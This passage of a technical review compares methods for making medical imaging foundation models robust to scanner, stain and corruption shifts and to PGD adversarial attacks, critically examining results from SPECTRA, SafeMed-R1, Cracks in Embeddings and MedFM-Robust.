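Fine-tuning also improved most benchmark results. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, with gains for all ten encoders. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance.

The headline figure of 43% makes the gains look larger than they are, because it describes positions in a ranking. For a linear classifier trained to recognise tissue types, the average F1 over the ten encoders was 83.2% before fine-tuning and 83.3% after. F1 rose for six encoders and fell for four. This is still a good result, since the encoders became much less sensitive to the hospital with almost no change in average F1.

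*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't specify the training objective or which weights changed, so it is unclear whether the researchers retrained the whole encoder or used small modules. One experiment suggests that the change reached deep into the network. After fine-tuning, the encoder H-Optimus-0 could match images of the same tissue from different scanners about eight layers earlier than before. Filiot and colleagues infer that correcting only the final features wouldn't entirely remove the scanner's influence.

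### The same gains with small modules

*Contrastive fine-tuning* presents an open alternative called SPECTRA, which trains LoRA modules with less than 5% as many weights as the encoder. Its training images show matching pieces of tissue under ten stains and five scanners, and the researchers kept three more stains and two more scanners for testing. SPECTRA takes a tile from one combination of stain and scanner and trains the encoder to find the matching tile among 900 from another combination. In its basic form, the loss for tile i is

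L = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of tile i and those of candidate j, and τ is 0.07. All the candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so the encoder can find the match only by looking at the tissue.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index for all seven encoders tested, with Phikon-v2 rising from 0.470 to 0.836. For the five encoders fine-tuned in both studies, the final scores were within 0.03 of those in the July study. The researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training, which inflates the result, but the average scores for gene activity and slide classification also rose for every encoder.

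The exception was the TCGA-uniform task, in which a classifier identifies 32 types of tumour. Scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points in those 20. TCGA assigns a code to each combination of hospital and cancer type, so signs of where a slide came from can reveal the diagnosis. The drop could mean that the encoders had stopped using this shortcut, or that they had lost real information about the tumours. The researchers say their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Predicted probabilities also became less reliable for four of the seven encoders.

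Removing the hospital information that classifiers can use as a shortcut would be worth a lower test score. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) shows that this information, when present in the features, can affect the diagnosis of a whole slide. As the researchers strengthened an artificial link between hospital and diagnosis, most of the classifiers they tested got much worse.

### A different scanner is not an attacker

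These studies measure robustness to a slide's origin, which does not guarantee robustness to attacks. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders trained on images paired with text, were the least influenced by which hospital a slide came from. But Marza and colleagues found that encoders of this type were generally more vulnerable to small PGD attacks than pathology encoders trained on images alone.

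Filiot and colleagues ran the same PGD test as part of the THUNDER benchmark. All ten encoders lost less F1 to the attack after fine-tuning, and the average loss fell from 35.3 to 26.2 points. The table shows five of the encoders.

| Encoder | Robustness index, before | Robustness index, after | F1 points lost to PGD, before | F1 points lost to PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 31.1 | 7.7 |
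| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 31.0 | 24.1 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 32.2 | 24.5 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 41.9 | 38.8 |

Fine-tuning against scanner differences therefore seems to help a little against attacks, but the two kinds of robustness don't rise together. Of the ten encoders, Phikon-v2 gained the most on the index and the second least under attack. Virchow2 hardly changed on the index but gained by far the most under attack. That gain should be checked for gradient masking, particularly because the researchers ran the benchmark in mixed precision, which can round very small gradients to zero. The default attack budget is also less than half a brightness step, and Marza and colleagues found that a budget of 0.035 badly damaged the encoders they tested. Nobody has reported how the fine-tuned encoders perform at that budget.

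There is good reason to doubt that the lack of a trade-off will carry over to attacks. The scanner used is unrelated to whether a patient has cancer, unless one hospital sends more cancer cases, so an encoder can ignore scanner differences without losing useful information. But non-robust features help predict the diagnosis, as the relabelling experiments on medical images showed, so an encoder that ignores them loses information it may not be able to replace.

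Scanner changes and adversarial perturbations also differ in how they move an encoder's features. Filiot and colleagues plotted H-Optimus-0's features for the same tissue on several scanners and found that changing the scanner moved all the tiles in nearly the same direction. An encoder can learn to ignore a few shared directions, but a PGD attacker chooses a new direction for every image, wherever the features are easiest to move.

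The argument has an exception, because some non-robust features may be traces of the scanner or file format, such as the compression grid in NCT-CRC-HE. Removing those would improve both kinds of robustness without harming diagnosis, and might explain some of the gains under attack.

### SafeMed-R1

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained model, Qwen3-VL-4B, directly against attacks. It is a general model with about four billion weights that answers questions about images. They used 71,333 image–question pairs for training and 17,662 for testing, all from OmniMedVQA, a collection that covers eight kinds of medical image, including CT, MRI, X-rays and skin photographs.

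They trained LoRA modules in two versions of the model. One learned to answer directly by imitating correct answers. The other wrote out its reasoning before answering, and had a second stage of training in which a separate model scored the quality of that reasoning. They trained the adversarial version of each with the min-max objective, using PGD.

| Training | Clean, direct answer | PGD, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | PGD, with reasoning |
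|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.43% | 26.07% | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial | 92.77% | 82.27% | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by 56 points for the direct model and 59 for the reasoning model, while clean accuracy fell by less than three points for both. The break-even share of attacked images is about 4.5%, much lower than the 15–18% for the two MedMNIST tasks in the earlier calculation. Pretraining may not explain the difference, because Rodriguez and colleagues' eight-layer network, which had no pretraining, had a similar break-even share on chest X-rays.

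The attack may also have been weak. Pramana and colleagues don't give its budget at test time, and they acknowledge using only PGD. Accuracy of about 25% is what guessing would give if most questions had four possible answers. A strong attack should push a model well below that, as PGD did to Ma and colleagues' networks. The training attack was mild too, with five steps of 0.002 and a limit of 0.01. According to the appendix, it altered the model's input embeddings (the numbers the model first converts its inputs into), but the main text describes changes to the image, so it is unclear how closely the training resembled the test.

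Before any medical training, the same model scored 78.0% on clean images and 59.5% under PGD. Ordinary training raised its clean accuracy by about 17 points but made it far easier to attack. The model may have gained some of that accuracy from fragile features, as critics of adversarial training would expect. But the untuned scores for each kind of image are all whole percentages, which suggests a much smaller test sample. The attack may also have worked less well on the untuned model.

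Pramana and colleagues attribute the reasoning model's two-point lead under attack to its written reasoning. That model also had a second round of adversarial training, which could explain the lead equally well. They also don't say whether the LoRA modules were in the part of the model that processes images, the part that processes language, or both. The study therefore doesn't show that the image features became harder for an attack to change, which would protect other tools that share the encoder.

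### Training only the final layers on chest X-rays

In *Cracks in Embeddings* (November 2026), Mansur, Yadav and Mishra tested the option that takes the least compute. They froze four encoders trained with JEPA, a method in which the encoder learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Three were trained on medical images and the fourth, I-JEPA, on everyday photographs. On top of each encoder they trained a small predictor, which adjusts the features, and a classifier for 14 chest conditions, using 78,468 X-rays.

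They then altered test images with random noise, brightness changes, contrast changes and two black-box attacks. They continued training one version of the final layers on both clean and altered images. The loss penalized wrong diagnoses on both and, like feature alignment in distillation, differences between their features.

Another version, trained only on clean images, replaced the features at each position with the nearest pattern in a codebook, a list of 128 typical feature patterns. In principle, this could erase a small disturbance, because slightly shifted features would usually have the same nearest pattern. The table gives AUCs, and those for altered images are averages over the five changes at their strongest.

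| Encoder | Original layers, clean | Original layers, altered | Trained on altered images, altered | Codebook, clean | Codebook, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Training on altered images helped I-JEPA most and made little difference to RadJEPA. With the codebook, every encoder did clearly worse on altered images than on clean ones. Mansur and colleagues conclude that a codebook isn't enough without training on altered images.

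The original layers performed poorly even on clean X-rays, with AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.65. A plain linear classifier on I-JEPA's unmodified features reached 0.75 on clean X-rays, so the original predictor apparently made the diagnosis worse. After training on altered images, I-JEPA's AUC on altered X-rays was 0.68, higher than the original layers achieved on clean ones. Some of the gain must therefore come from repairing badly trained layers. For CheXWorld, repeating the training from three other random starting points gave an average AUC of 0.58 instead of 0.62, which halves its gain.

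Training and testing also used the same five types of change, so the experiment can't show how well the layers would work on an unfamiliar one. One of the two attacks hardly worked. Although it could change pixels by up to 0.20, or 51 brightness steps, it left the original AUC unchanged for three of the four encoders.

The codebook comparison isn't quite fair either. CheXWorld's AUC on altered images was slightly higher with the codebook (0.63) than after training on altered images (0.62), and the codebook looks worse only because it started from a higher clean score. The codebook version also adds the original features back in before the classifier, so a disturbance can bypass the codebook, as it can in Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' module. A version without this bypass would test the idea better.

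### LoRA against full fine-tuning

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) compared interventions at different places in the same models. The benchmark used two pretrained segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. Each learned to outline lesions or organs in five datasets, including skin photographs, brain MRI and images of the bowel. Cui and colleagues then corrupted the test images with noise, blur and artefacts typical of each kind of image. They measured overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area the two cover.

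Average overlap fell by 0.048 after LoRA tuning, 0.025 after full fine-tuning, and 0.029 after training only the decoder, the final part that draws the outline. Most of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from one model, SAM-Med2D, so it may not mean that LoRA generally makes models fragile. Under the general corruptions, SAM-Med2D lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning, while MedSAM lost 0.025 and 0.021.

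The LoRA models also did worse on clean images than the models in which only the decoder was retrained, in all ten combinations of model and dataset. LoRA may have needed different settings, since every method apparently used the same learning rate and number of training rounds.

The comparison covers segmentation under accidental corruption, and Cui and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks. They also used LoRA to train two models in visual grounding, the task of finding the part of an image that a text describes. Under corruption, accuracy on that task fell from 65.4% to 22.3% for MedGemma and from 69.2% to 29.0% for its successor. They tried no other form of tuning on that task, so LoRA may not be the cause of the drop.

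LoRA did much better in SPECTRA and SafeMed-R1, where training explicitly rewarded stable features or correct answers under attack. The training objective may therefore matter more than the number of weights changed. Wang, Ding and Wang's experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this, since updating a well-chosen 5% of the weights in the main layers gave as much robustness as updating all of them. Small modules are therefore a reasonable first choice for hardening a shared medical encoder, if the developer trains them against the kind of change that matters. The case for training only the final layers is weaker, because the encoder's features remain as easy to change as before.
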